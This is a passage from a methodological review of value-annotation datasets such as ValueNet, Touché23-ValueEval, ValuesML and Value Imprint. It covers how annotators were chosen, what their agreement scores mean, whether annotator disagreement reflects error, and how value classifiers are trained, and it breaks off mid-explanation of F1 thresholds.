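Mirzakhmedova and colleagues included some real discussion. They took 1,098 arguments from the Conference on the Future of Europe, an online platform where citizens posted proposals and commented on each other's. The team extracted a conclusion from each proposal and one or more premises from the comments, and made sure that the results resembled the older arguments in length and structure. They treated other sources similarly. For the Nahj al-Balagha, a collection of Islamic sermons, letters and sayings, they rephrased a few statements so that some arguments would oppose their conclusions. This editing makes the material uniform, which helps with training a classifier, but it also removes most of what made the comments conversational, such as thanks, concessions and references to what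 somebody else had just written.

### Choosing and training the annotators

ValueNet tested its crowdworkers against the judgments of two PhD students, who had labelled a small set of situations and kept 100 on which they agreed. Each worker answered ten questions at a time, two of them hidden checks from this set. Of the 681 workers who tried the task, 443 passed. Some test is necessary because some crowdworkers click at random. But this one can't distinguish a careless worker from a careful one who disagrees with the students, so it also selects people who share the students' views.

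Kiesel and colleagues recruited only workers in the United States with an approval rate of at least 98 per cent. They let applicants do up to three tasks, checked the results by hand and chose 27 people for the bulk of the work. These workers also labelled the arguments from Africa, China and India, and Kiesel and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may misread values in texts from another culture. When Mirzakhmedova and colleagues repeated the procedure for 4,780 new arguments, 13 of the 27 took part again.

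In Value Imprint, the research team did the annotation. Four annotators had graduate-level education in fields such as ethics, computing and design, and the fifth was an undergraduate studying web programming. They held several rounds of discussion and practice before the main work, then kept meeting to cross-check labels and settle questions. People who create a scheme and discuss it for weeks will develop habits that aren't in the written definitions, so outsiders with only the definitions would probably agree less.

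ValuesML had the most elaborate training. Its 66 annotators all had research experience with values. They read a guide and then practised with flashcards at four levels of difficulty. Each card showed a sentence and some candidate values. Before starting, they all annotated the same speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and compared results. Language leaders met every week to decide on hard cases and added their decisions to the guide.

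Scharfbillig and colleagues' main argument for using expert annotators is that they stay closer to Schwartz's theory. In earlier work they cite, experts' alpha was only about 0.10 higher than that of non-experts. Staying close to the theory matters if researchers want to compare the labels with surveys based on it, but crowdworkers may be the better choice for learning what ordinary readers would see in a text.

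### What the annotators had to decide

ValueNet's workers had the easiest decision, since they saw one value with its definition and didn't have to choose among ten. However, their three possible answers combine whether the value is relevant with whether the text supports or opposes it. Qiu and colleagues give the example "forcing my daughter to sleep in her own bed". If the value is benevolence, one worker might answer "yes" because the parent is looking after the child's sleep, and another "no" because the child is miserable. A worker who notices both reasons has no suitable answer.

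For each argument, Kiesel and colleagues' workers asked "Why is that good?" and considered all 54 values as possible answers. This took them 2 minutes and 40 seconds per argument on average, just under three seconds per value, including reading time. Kiesel and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the difficulty of handling 54 values at once, and note that workers sometimes confused one value with another despite the descriptions.

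The format also affects how many values people find. Kiesel and colleagues told workers that one to five values were typical and that they should avoid more than ten. In Touché23-ValueEval, 94 per cent of arguments have at least two of the 54 values and only 18 arguments have none. In ValuesML, where annotators had to notice a value without a prompt and highlight the passage, about half of the sentences have none. Some of this difference comes from the texts themselves, because an argument gives a reason, while a news sentence may just report a vote. But someone asked whether an argument *might* appeal to having a comfortable life will often say yes, even if they wouldn't have thought of comfort unprompted.

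ValuesML's annotators also marked each value as attained, constrained or undecided. The guidelines favoured "attained" in ambiguous cases. Scharfbillig and colleagues report that texts presented most values as attained more often than constrained, with the exception of security. The preference for "attained" in the guidelines must account for some of that pattern, though not for the result on security.

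Obi and colleagues' annotators gave each exchange one label, so they had to drop any second value. They labeled a request for help with anxiety around people "empathy and helpfulness", although the user's own goal is better described as well-being. Obi and colleagues acknowledge that exchanges often involve several values and that picking the dominant one is subjective.

### From several answers to one label

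Qiu and colleagues kept a situation only if at least three of its four workers gave the same answer ("yes", "no" or "unrelated"). This filter suits their stated aim of limiting ValueNet to commonly agreed attitudes, but it removes hard cases from the test set as well as the training set. A classifier's score on ValueNet will therefore tend to overstate how well it would do on unfiltered texts.

They also released an "augmented" version that puts low-agreement items back with the label "unrelated". This seems a mistake. If two workers say that forcing a child to sleep alone serves benevolence and two say it harms benevolence, the item is labeled "unrelated" even though all four think it relevant.

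For the arguments, Kiesel and colleagues combined the three workers' answers with a statistical method called MACE, which estimates how reliable each annotator is from the pattern of everyone's answers and gives the reliable ones more weight. This protects well against people who answer at random, but it may also discount someone who regularly notices a value that others miss. MACE assigned more than ten values to each of 48 arguments, and the team cut these by hand to the five to seven most prevalent.

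Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also used MACE, but had a co-author who is an expert on human values review 727 arguments on which the workers had disagreed, about 15 per cent of the new arguments. These included arguments from the Nahj al-Balagha and the *New York Times*, and others where MACE's confidence in its answer was low. The final labels for the reviewed arguments therefore depend on a single reader, even though three other people had already labelled them.

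In ValuesML, a label stood if two annotators had highlighted the same passage with the same value and direction. A passage that both had left blank counted as having no value. Specialists called curators reviewed every disagreement and could choose one of the labels, change the boundaries of the passage or discard the annotation.

One disagreement was about a rule change meant to get more qualified school bus drivers on the road, so that children get to school safely. One annotator labelled the passage "universalism: concern" and the other "security: societal". Both readings are reasonable. But the guidelines told annotators to look for the dominant value, and curators were to assign several only where the distinction was unclear, so usually only one of the two labels would be kept. The final data therefore mainly record the most prominent value in each sentence. A classifier that finds both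 values in the bus sentence may be right about the text and still lose points, because one of them is marked absent in the test data.

Curation also depends on there being a second opinion. About 12 per cent of the texts had only one annotator, so nobody could disagree.

### Why the agreement scores cannot be ranked

| Dataset | Score | What the score compares |
|---|---|---|
| Value Imprint | alpha 0.85 | Five researchers choosing one of seven categories for 200 exchanges |
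| Webis-ArgValues-22 | alpha 0.49 | Three crowdworkers answering yes or no, averaged over 54 values |
| ValuesML | alpha 0.486 | Experts choosing among 19 values for passages that both had highlighted |
| ValueNet | kappa 0.48 | Four crowdworkers answering yes, no or unrelated about a given value |
| Touché23-ValueEval, new arguments | alpha 0.41 | Three crowdworkers answering yes or no about 54 values |

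These scores measure different things, so Value Imprint's much higher score does not mean its result is better than the others.

Value Imprint's agreement score of 0.85 covers 200 exchanges, about 3 per cent of the total, which the team labelled after its rounds of discussion. If the 200 had the same mix of values as the full dataset, the annotators agreed about 89 per cent of the time. That is impressive, but the categories were broad, and two of them covered most of the material. The score also doesn't directly measure agreement on the other 6,301 exchanges.

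The ValuesML score leaves out much of the difficulty of annotating values, because Scharfbillig and colleagues calculated it only where two annotators' highlighted passages shared at least half of their words. If one annotator highlighted a sentence and the other did not, the score did not count this as a disagreement. Suppose two annotators each highlight 40 sentences, 20 of which are the same, and choose the same value for 12 of those 20. They agree on 60 per cent of the sentences that count towards the score, but on only 20 per cent of the 60 sentences that at least one of them highlighted.

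*The Moralization Corpus* (2025) presents a collection of passages that use moral language to support demands. Two annotators with a background in linguistics decided whether each passage was moralising, and reached a kappa of 0.71. Six trained annotators then labelled the values in the passages that qualified. The kappa measures agreement only on whether a passage was moralising, not on which values it expressed.

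ValueNet's workers did not have to choose among values, because the keyword search had already determined the value. Qiu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.48 for the answers before filtering. The filter kept only situations where at least three of the four answers matched, so agreement in the released data must be higher.

Even the two most similar scores are hard to compare. Annotators labeled the new arguments in Touché23-ValueEval using the same interface as for Webis-ArgValues-22, but agreement fell from 0.49 to 0.41. The harder texts or the changes among the workers may have caused the drop. Part of the difference may also come from the calculation, because Kiesel and colleagues averaged a separate alpha for each value, while Mirzakhmedova and colleagues report an overall alpha.

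The same answers can produce very different figures, as Chetvergov and colleagues show with 1,000 Russian texts. Twelve people took part, and each text got two labels. They compared these labels with a reference label that two language models had chosen jointly.

| Comparison | Matching labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the two people matches the reference | 95.0% | not given |
| One person's label against the reference | 78.1% | 0.756 |
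| The two people against each other | 62.4% | 0.582 |
| Both people match the reference | 61.1% | not given |

All of these figures are correct, but the kappa of 0.582 is the relevant one for judging whether people agree with each other. Reported alone, the 95 per cent would make the task look almost solved, and the 61 per cent would make it look unreliable.

Comparisons are safer within a single dataset. ValuesML's language teams all used the same guide and training, yet alpha for the nineteen values ranged from 0.340 in German to 0.680 in Greek. Only the Greek team passed 0.667, a common threshold for acceptable reliability. Team size may explain only part of this gap. The Greek team had five annotators and the German team had ten, and a small group may settle on shared habits more easily, but the Dutch team had only four and reached 0.380. Differences in the texts or in how the teams worked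 together could explain the rest, but the scores alone aren't enough to separate these explanations.

### Conversations that people have labelled

No corpus seems to exist in which people have labelled Schwartz's values turn by turn in real conversations of any length. Value Imprint comes closest in size. The Anthropic preference data it uses include conversations with several turns, but Obi and colleagues gave each conversation a single label, without recording which speaker or turn it applied to.

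In *Identifying Links Between Human Values and Persuasion* (2023), Donaldson, Evdokimov and colleagues at the University of Richmond set out to test whether people are more persuasive when they appeal to values the other person cares about. They collected more than 146,000 posts and comments from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. They reduced these to 2,370 sets, each with a post, a comment that won a delta and a comment that didn't.

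Donaldson and colleagues never got their annotation past the test stage. In one round, they compared two value systems and labelled only the relevant clauses. In another, they labelled each sentence with several values, one or none. They also labelled sentences from ValueNet to check whether they understood the values in the same way. They describe agreement in all the rounds only as "relatively low". They then prepared a simpler task for crowdworkers, who would score each value as 1, 0 or −1 for a whole post or comment and pick the sentence that best illustrated it. They never launched this task because agreement had been so uneven.

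They concluded that annotators would do better with fewer, broader values. That would probably help, but perhaps not by much, since merging nineteen values into ten raised agreement only slightly in ValuesML. Even if the crowd task had succeeded, it would not have produced a corpus of long conversations, because the team kept only comments made directly on the original post. Each set had an opening statement and two separate replies to it.

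Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh later studied the same question on the same forum, and they did follow the exchanges between a poster and a commenter. They used a language model for the labelling, as Koo and colleagues did for private chats.

*The Moral Integrity Corpus* (2022) labels very short exchanges, using moral foundations instead of Schwartz's values. Each item is an opinion question and a chatbot's answer. Annotators described the moral content of the answer as a general rule of thumb and recorded which foundations the rule involved, how widely people would accept it and how serious it would be to break it. The corpus stops at one question and one answer because dialogues can become "long and complex", so it leaves out much of what makes conversation interesting, which happens after the first answer.

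*The Expression of Moral Values in the Twitter Debate*, by Stranisci, De Leonardis and colleagues, describes a corpus of 862 pairs of Italian tweets, each a tweet about immigration or minorities and a reply to it. Nine students labelled at least 250 pairs each. They chose the most relevant moral foundation for each tweet, or none, and noted whether the tweet focused on respecting a moral rule or breaking it. For replies, they also recorded whether the reply attacked, supported or simply continued the first tweet.

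Fleiss's kappa for the foundation was 0.32 for opening tweets and 0.17 for replies, probably because replies are harder to understand. When a politician tweeted "Forward together to defend Italy!", someone replied "defend from whom?" The reply mocks an appeal to loyalty, but only a reader who has seen the first tweet could know that. Another reply asks how many migrants the writer could host with 49 million euros. Annotators need to know that critics accused the Lega party of stealing this sum to recognize the reply as an accusation of cheating.

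Part of the gap may come from how kappa is calculated, though. Among the labels the annotators settled on, fairness accounts for about 53 per cent of replies but only 29 per cent of opening tweets. That raises chance agreement for replies and so lowers their kappa. With those proportions, the same raw agreement of 48 per cent would give a kappa of about 0.32 for opening tweets and 0.20 for replies. The calculation is rough because it leaves out tweets with no moral content and those on which the annotators never agreed. Still, it suggests that the two scores may overstate how much harder replies are to annotate.

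Low agreement is an especially serious problem when researchers need every part of an exchange. At least some annotators agreed on all five labels for only 487 of the 862 pairs, and removing tweets with no moral content left Stranisci and colleagues with 253. A ten-turn conversation contains five such pairs, and if each independently had the same chance of meeting the agreement standard, only about 6 per cent of conversations could be kept whole. A corpus of long conversations would therefore have to include turns on which annotators disagree.

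Money is a smaller obstacle, because a funded project could afford to label a thousand conversations. At the speed of Kiesel and colleagues' workers, three people would need a combined 2 hours and 40 minutes to label a twenty-turn conversation, or about 2,700 hours for a thousand of them. At those workers' average pay of $8.12 an hour, that would cost roughly $22,000, plus pay for the time spent rereading earlier turns.

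## Whether disagreement between annotators is error

When annotators disagree about a text, most dataset builders still settle on one answer, by majority vote, a statistical model or an expert's decision. This makes sense if disagreement consists of mistakes about a correct label. The argument for that view assumes that the text itself determines which values it expresses, that readers with enough training come to agree on those values, and that any remaining mistakes are random, so averaging several people's answers removes them.

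Perspectivism is the opposing view that disagreement between annotators is informative, because people can read the same text differently without any of them being wrong. A perspectivist keeps each annotator's answers and may try to predict how a particular person would label a text. Epstein and colleagues defend this view for value labels, and their study of posts on X is the largest test of it.

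### Does the text fix the value?

*Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) quotes an argument that a multi-party system "would bring many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". One annotator labelled it universalism and another labelled it achievement and personal security. Homayounirad and colleagues suggest that the first was thinking of equal opportunities and the second of a system that deals with problems more effectively. Neither reason is in the quoted words, so each annotator had to supply one.

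Epstein and colleagues let raters explain their answers. One post described an American football player thanking a fourth-grade teacher. One rater saw caring and dependability in it, and another saw achievement, writing "It is about his success." Another post reported that a solar storm was about to reach Earth. One rater saw care for others in the decision to share the news, while another thought of the northern lights and chose humility and appreciation of nature.

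A defender of single labels has a good reply to the football case. The post expresses both caring and achievement, so the correct answer includes both, and each rater found one of them. The reply works less well for the storm case, because one rater judged the act of posting and the other judged the event, and the text doesn't show which of these to label.

Unclear questions of this kind can produce a lot of disagreement. *Agree to Disagree*, Pretnar Žagar's account published by the University of Helsinki, describes a test with 140 parliamentary speeches in seven languages. Colleagues read the sentences that mentioned AI and chose up to three of 67 values for each speech. Only the Finnish and Slovenian speeches, 20 of each, had more than one annotator. Agreement on these was poor by every measure, except that kappa for the Finnish speeches was above 0.2.

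Pretnar Žagar gives four reasons for the low agreement scores. The list allowed 50,184 answers, and some of its values were near-synonyms, such as compassion and empathy. One annotator abstained on 7 of 20 speeches, while another labelled most of those. The annotators also disagreed about whose values to record. In one speech, the British MP Olukemi Badenoch said that many colleagues saw driverless cars as a threat to their hobby, but asked them to think of people who hate driving. An annotator might record safety as the colleagues' value or convenience as the speaker's, and could attribute independence to either side. A shorter list and clearer instructions would remove much of this disagreement, so the low scores are weak evidence that the speeches had no definite values.

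Instructions can settle some questions in advance. The guidelines in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) count "I never went to church" as expressing tradition, even though the statement goes against tradition. They also warn annotators that "in many cases, there is no single correct answer". Epstein and colleagues list this work among those that presume one correct answer, but that description doesn't fit its guidelines, at least.

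### Do trained readers converge?

Epstein and colleagues collected posts from the feeds of 281 American X users, used GPT-4o to find posts likely to express the rarer values, and ended up with 5,211 posts. The 1,079 raters practised on four invented posts with obvious values, and couldn't continue until they chose the right answers. They then took a test with four more posts, and anyone with fewer than two correct answers had to stop. Those who passed each rated 30 posts for nineteen values on a scale from 0 to 6. They started with broad groups of values and went on to the narrower ones only if they thought the post expressed the group. A typical post had six raters.

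To measure agreement on a post, the team ranked the nineteen values by each person's ratings and calculated the Spearman correlation between two people's rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.201, which is low.

Epstein and colleagues call this measure extremely conservative, meaning that it understates agreement. Most ratings are zeros, so raising one value from 0 to 1 can move it past a dozen others in the ranking. If two raters each give a 1 to a single value, but choose different values, they agree on 17 of the 19 values, yet their correlation is slightly negative (−1/18). If either rater gives only zeros, the correlation is undefined and the calculation omits that pair, even when both raters gave only zeros and so agreed perfectly. The team therefore treats the figures as useful for comparisons but not as absolute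 scores. Omitting perfect matches biases the average downwards. The negative correlation in the first case seems fairer, since those two raters agreed only about which values were absent.

The training was also light. If the gating questions were effectively yes-or-no questions, someone guessing at random would pass 69 per cent of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence of what thorough training could achieve.

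Experts agree with each other somewhat more than lay people do. *Detecting value-expressive text posts in Russian social media* (Milkova, Rudnev and Okolskaya, 2023) compared the two groups on 804 posts from the social network VKontakte and reported an alpha of 0.54 for three experts and 0.44 for crowdworkers. This is the gap of about 0.10 that Scharfbillig and colleagues cite. The annotators judged only whether a post expressed any value at all, which is easier than saying which one.

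Expertise may not explain the whole gap. The experts were Milkova and colleagues, who had written the instructions. The crowdworkers labeled in changing groups of three, drawn from 54 people, so they had less chance to develop shared habits.

Experts asked to name the values don't reliably agree either. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026), six specialists in ethnographic analysis chose the most prominent values in 12 interviews with people from China, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.389.

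Agreement also depends on the design of the task. In *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, Milkova and Rudnev (2026) had three experts answer yes or no for one value at a time, with 200 posts per value. Kappa averaged 0.30 and ranged from 0.09 for conformity to 0.53 for hedonism. Three other experts read 1,000 different posts and could give each one several values. Milkova and Rudnev report an overall kappa of 0.60 for this version, but the average of its ten separate kappas, 0.49, is the fairer comparison with 0.30.

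That is still a large improvement. The new experts and posts may account for some of it, but seeing all ten values together probably helped. An annotator asked only about conformity might apply that label to a post that fits tradition better. Merging the ten values into four broad groups raised the average again, to 0.56, so some of the remaining disagreement was between closely related values.

Careful selection of texts doesn't remove disagreement either. Chetvergov and colleagues had two language models label 43,165 texts, kept the one third on which the models agreed, and took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value. Two people who each chose one main value per text still disagreed on 38 per cent of these.

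### Does averaging remove the noise?

If people differ only through random mistakes, averaging should help by a predictable amount. Suppose each person's rating is a shared reading plus an independent error, and two people's ratings correlate at *r*. The expected correlation between one person and the average of *k* others is then

*r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*))

With *r* at 0.201 and five other raters, the formula gives 0.33. Epstein and colleagues measured 0.260, so averaging helped, but less than the formula predicts. Some of the shortfall may be because they rounded the averages to whole numbers and because the formula is only approximate for rank correlations. The rest could be because people's departures from the shared reading are not independent.

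As *k* grows, the formula approaches √*r*, which is 0.45 here. A model that predicted the shared reading perfectly could therefore agree with each person much better than two people agree with each other, even without any information about individual readers. This affects how to interpret the results for the language models, which the team tested on 1,496 posts held out from training.

| What each person's ratings are compared with | Average rank correlation |
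|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| One other person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on 600 high-consensus posts | 0.294 |
| The fine-tuned model, personalised with 25 questions | 0.334 |

The fine-tuned model agreed with people about as well as the average of eight or more other raters did. This result favours the single-label view, because it means people share a reading to some extent and a model can learn it.

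However, averaging can't remove a tendency that many raters share. For example, raters tended to see values they held themselves. This was true of eight of the nineteen values: dominance, resources, achievement, both kinds of self-direction, stimulation and both kinds of security. A group of ambitious raters would therefore tend to see more achievement, and adding more ambitious raters would make the average steadier without correcting it. A habit of giving high ratings on every scale probably doesn't explain this pattern, because it should have affected all nineteen values. Republicans were also more likely than others to see certain values, including hedonism, humility and the protection of nature.

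Milkova and colleagues found a similar pattern between experts and crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' majority label matched the experts' label for only 65 per cent of the posts that the experts thought expressed a value. The crowdworkers tended to miss values in political complaints, in posts about enjoying life and in parents' proud remarks, such as "Another one of my princesses has grown up!" Hiring more crowdworkers would probably not have changed this. Nor were the crowdworkers clearly wrong. The question was whether a post reflects "the importance of some idea, phenomenon, or quality", and reasonable people could disagree about whether a parent's pride does that.

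### Predicting what one person will see

If disagreement were only noise, a person's answers about some posts would not help predict how that person's reading of other posts differs from the shared one. Epstein and colleagues tested this with 25 calibration questions, chosen for how well they distinguish between people.

In a preliminary study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts for all nineteen values, giving 570 pairs of a post and a value. The team subtracted each pair's average rating, leaving each person's difference from the group. They then used principal component analysis to find patterns in these differences, meaning sets of pairs on which the same people tended to give unusually high or low ratings. The first 25 patterns accounted for 86 per cent of the variation. The team turned the most heavily weighted pair in each pattern into a question. Two of the questions are how far "getting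 the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects hedonism and how far it reflects novelty.

Every rater in the main study answered these questions. For each value, the team trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict a person's rating of a post from their 25 answers and the fine-tuned model's scores for that post. This raised the correlation from 0.294 to 0.334. The gain was larger for men and for Republicans, perhaps because the consensus suited them less well.

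This is modest evidence for perspectivism. Fine-tuning on the shared reading had raised the correlation by 0.129, and the personalisation step added 0.040. Some of that 0.040 may come from correcting the fine-tuned model's general mistakes, because the forests learned from ratings of about 3,000 posts, compared with 600 for the fine-tuned model. A forest trained without the 25 answers would separate the two effects, but the published comparison doesn't include one. The forests changed the predictions for humility more than for any other value, although none of the 25 questions is about humility. Answers about other values may have helped there, but a general correction would also explain the change.

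In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) tried to predict people's value labels from their other annotations. Five people labelled the sentiment, emotion, argument, topic and values of 50 comments from a survey on energy policy in a Dutch municipality. Their agreement on values was no better than chance (kappa 0.01). A language model given no information about the annotators predicted their value labels with an average F1 of 0.217. When the prompt included all four other kinds of annotation, for that comment and nine similar ones, the average rose to 0.35. One annotator's score rose from 0.228 to 0.444, and another's only from 0.230 to 0.298.

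The improvement is interesting, but the study is very small, and the gain may not come from information about the annotator. A summary of the argument and topic could help a model understand a comment whoever wrote it. A good check would be to give the model a different annotator's annotations. If the scores rose just as much, the gain would come from information about the comment rather than the annotator.

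### Which values people dispute most

To compare values, Epstein and colleagues calculated how far each person's rating was, on average, from the mean of the other raters' ratings. The table also gives average ratings for posts that GPT-4o had flagged as expressing the value and for the other posts.

| Value | Average distance from other raters | Average rating, flagged posts | Average rating, other posts |
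|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1.62 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Humility | 1.62 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Dependability | 1.51 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Preservation of nature | 0.74 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Resources | 0.69 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Dominance | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Personal security | 0.41 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Raters appear to agree most about personal security largely because they seldom see it in a post. Suppose that six raters all give it a 0 on 83 posts out of 100, and that on the other 17 posts three of them give it a 0 and three give it a 4. On those 17 posts, each rater is 2.4 points from the average of the other five. Over all 100 posts, the average distance is 0.41, the same as the real figure for personal security, even though these imaginary raters never agree that a post expresses it.

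Agreement about the preservation of nature seems more genuine. Raters gave it high scores on the flagged posts and low scores elsewhere, so they could apparently recognise it. The posts flagged for humility scored barely higher on it than the rest, and the difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o and the raters seem to have had different ideas of what humility looks like in a post.

Annotators may disagree about caring partly because its definition covers only the welfare of one's own group. One of the 25 calibration questions is about how much a post reflects caring. In the post, a politician announces health care for Korean American veterans. The answer depends on whether the veterans belong to the politician's group, which is unclear from the post.

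For eight of the values, people were more likely to see the value if they held it themselves. None of the three most disputed values is among these eight, so this effect doesn't explain the largest disagreements.

How the values rank by disagreement also depends on the texts. Homayounirad and colleagues found that people disagreed more often about achievement than about dependability in the arguments they studied, the reverse of the result for posts on X. They suggest that achievement is more subjective because it is tied to personal goals. But if arguments appeal to dependability less often than posts do, that alone could make dependability look less disputed.

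### Predicting which texts will divide people

Homayounirad and colleagues also tried to predict disagreement between annotators. They used the original crowdworkers' answers from Touché23-ValueEval, limited to eight common values and the four annotators whose labelled arguments overlapped most. For each value, they counted an argument as subjective if the four annotators did not all give the same answer.

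One method predicted each annotator's labels and then checked whether the predictions differed. Its best F1 was 0.36, below the 0.51 for random guessing. The other method trained a model directly on whether the annotators had disagreed, and its best F1 was 0.80.

The gap between the methods may be exaggerated. The first method's precision was well below random guessing, which is strange if both were tested on the same data. The team added paraphrased examples to balance the data for the direct method only, so the proportion of disputed arguments may have differed. Still, the direct method's score suggests that an argument's wording contains clues about whether people will disagree.

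*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a similar result for labelling tasks that don't involve values. Experts agreed with one another 93 per cent of the time on texts that language models labelled alike, but only 60 per cent of the time on texts that the models labelled differently. Crowdworkers agreed less than experts on the texts that models labelled alike, and their agreement didn't fall in the same way on the others. This suggests that difficult texts cause much of the disagreement among experts, while carelessness or lack of skill matters more among crowdworkers.

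Predictable disagreement can still be error. For example, people disagree more about long sums than short ones, even though every sum has a right answer. Homayounirad and colleagues accept that their measure can mix subjectivity with noise, and mention two remedies from earlier work, which are letting annotators discuss their answers and checking whether their explanations hold up. Asking the same people to label the same texts again a few weeks later would also help, because careless answers should often change while stable differences in how people read the texts should persist.

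### What to do with the disagreement

Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, propose a compromise between one label for everybody and a separate model for each annotator. They group annotations by the values behind them, using the annotators' written reasons or an existing list such as Schwartz's, and train a model to give reliable probabilities for each group. If the model gives a 70 per cent chance of "yes" for many of a group's answers, about 70 per cent of those answers should be "yes". They apply this mainly to judgements such as whether a chatbot's reply is toxic, but the idea could also apply to value labels. The version based on written reasons needs an annotator's reason before it can predict their answer, which is a weakness because the reason often reveals the answer.

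A single label is still reasonable if the aim is to estimate what most readers would see, for example when comparing party manifestos. It is less suitable for a social media feed tuned to one person's values, since that person may read the posts differently from most readers. Either way, researchers need the individual answers to measure how much readers differed. Homayounirad and colleagues knew of only one available value dataset that included several people's separate answers for each text, Touché23-ValueEval.

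## How a value classifier is trained

Most value classifiers learn from the final labels, which don't record disagreement between annotators. The designer chooses whether the classifier outputs a score, a single category or a set of yes-or-no answers. Each form needs its own loss function, a formula that measures how far the outputs are from the labels.

| Classifier | Input | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
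| ValueNet | A value's name and a one-sentence situation | One score from −1 to 1 | Squared error |
| Value Imprint | An exchange with a chatbot, up to 128 tokens | One of seven categories | Class-weighted cross-entropy |
| Multi-label models for ValuesML | A sentence from a news article or manifesto | Nineteen probabilities | Binary cross-entropy |

All three use BERT, an early pretrained transformer, or later networks of the same kind, such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

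### One score for each value

Qiu and colleagues put the name of a value before each situation as a special token, which has its own learned representation. Given the benevolence token and "forcing my daughter to sleep in her own bed", the network produces a benevolence score between −1 and 1. Scoring a situation on all ten values takes ten passes through the network, one per value.

The loss is the squared difference between the score and the label. For a situation labelled "yes" (+1), a score of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.36, and a score of −0.4 gives 1.96. Qiu and colleagues rounded the scores to the nearest whole number to compare them with the workers' answers, so any score between −0.5 and 0.5 became "unrelated". They say a sigmoid function kept the scores between −1 and 1. An ordinary sigmoid only gives numbers between 0 and 1, so they must have rescaled it or used a similar function.

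Squared error is a poor fit for these labels because it treats "unrelated" as halfway between "yes" and "no". Suppose the network can't determine whether sleeping alone is good or bad for the daughter, and the two are equally likely. The score with the lowest expected loss is then 0, which rounds to "unrelated", although the situation is clearly related to benevolence. BERT's results fit this explanation. It correctly labelled only 39 per cent of the "yes" items, and fewer than half of its "unrelated" predictions were right.

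The ten passes also score each situation for ten values, but in the training data workers judged each situation for only one. Qiu and colleagues could therefore test only one of the ten scores per situation.

The overall results are now mainly of historical interest. BERT had an accuracy of 0.61, barely better than the 0.58 of fastText, a simpler method that averages representations of words. BERT's errors were smaller, though, with a mean squared error of 0.39 compared with fastText's 0.66. BART, another transformer, had the highest accuracy, at 0.67, but the reason may be its loss function rather than the network, since Qiu and colleagues trained it with cross-entropy instead of squared error. BART's F1 of zero on "no" is probably a reporting error.

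RoBERTa's results contain another likely error. Qiu and colleagues also trained each model on a "balanced" version of the data, from which they had removed many benevolence items. All eleven of RoBERTa's figures are the same for both versions, while every other model's figures changed, so somebody probably copied the row by mistake.

### One category for each text

Obi and colleagues trained RoBERTa to choose one of seven categories for each exchange with a chatbot. The network gives seven probabilities that add up to 1, and the category with the highest probability becomes the label. The training loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct category. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30.

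With plain cross-entropy, a network can achieve a low average loss by doing well on common categories and badly on rare ones. Obi and colleagues counteracted this with class weights, which multiply the loss for each example. They computed them with a standard software function, whose "balanced" setting uses this formula:

weight = all examples / (number of categories × examples in this category)

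Justice and rights, the rarest category, would have a weight of 6,501 / (7 × 203), or about 4.6. Information seeking, the most common, would have a weight of 6,501 / (7 × 2,403), or about 0.39. One justice exchange would then count as much as about twelve information-seeking ones, and every category would have the same total weight. The actual weights may differ slightly because Obi and colleagues trained on only 80 per cent of the exchanges.

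Training also used weighted random sampling to choose the examples for each step. If the sampling favoured rare categories in the same proportion as the loss weights, it compensated for the imbalance a second time. Training would have used each justice exchange twelve times as often as each information-seeking one, and weighted its loss twelve times as heavily each time. A classifier trained this way would tend to predict the rare categories too often.

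The 128-token limit is a bigger problem for conversations. A token is a word or part of a word, and 128 tokens is roughly 95 English words. Standard software discards everything after the limit, so the label for a long conversation depends on the user's first message and perhaps the start of the first reply. In Anthropic's preference data, the preferred and rejected conversations in a pair usually differ only in the last reply. If that reply starts after the limit, the classifier receives the same text for both conversations and must give them the same label, even if the two replies express different values. RoBERTa accepts up to 512 tokens, so a higher limit was possible.

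The classifier's accuracy was about 80 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for always answering "information seeking". When people checked 500 of its labels, they judged 84 per cent correct. That figure may be slightly too high, since people may accept a plausible label that they would not have chosen themselves. Obi and colleagues weighted each category's F1 by its size, so justice counted for only about 3 per cent of the average. Macro-F1 would have been more informative about the rare categories.

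### One probability and one threshold for each value

A multi-label model calculates each value's probability separately, so the probabilities needn't add up to 1. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, give the example of a manifesto sentence saying that an apprenticeship shouldn't rule out going to university. The sentence appeals to both achievement and self-direction, and a multi-label model can give both a high probability.

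Binary cross-entropy adds up a loss for every value. The loss is −ln(*p*) if the value is present and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is absent, where *p* is the model's probability that the value is present. If a text expressed only achievement and self-direction, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, those two would add 0.51 and 1.20. The other seventeen values would each add a small loss that grows with the probability the model gave them.

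Since most values are absent from most sentences, models learn to give low probabilities. With a threshold of 0.5, Yeste and Rosso's DeBERTa model had a macro-F1 of 0.282. They chose the threshold that worked best on validation data, which are labelled texts kept out of both training and testing. This raised macro-F1 to 0.317 without changing the network. A separate threshold for each value gave 0.319, which is no real improvement.

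The best threshold for F1 is low for a mathematical reason. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × correct positives / (predicted positives + actual positives)

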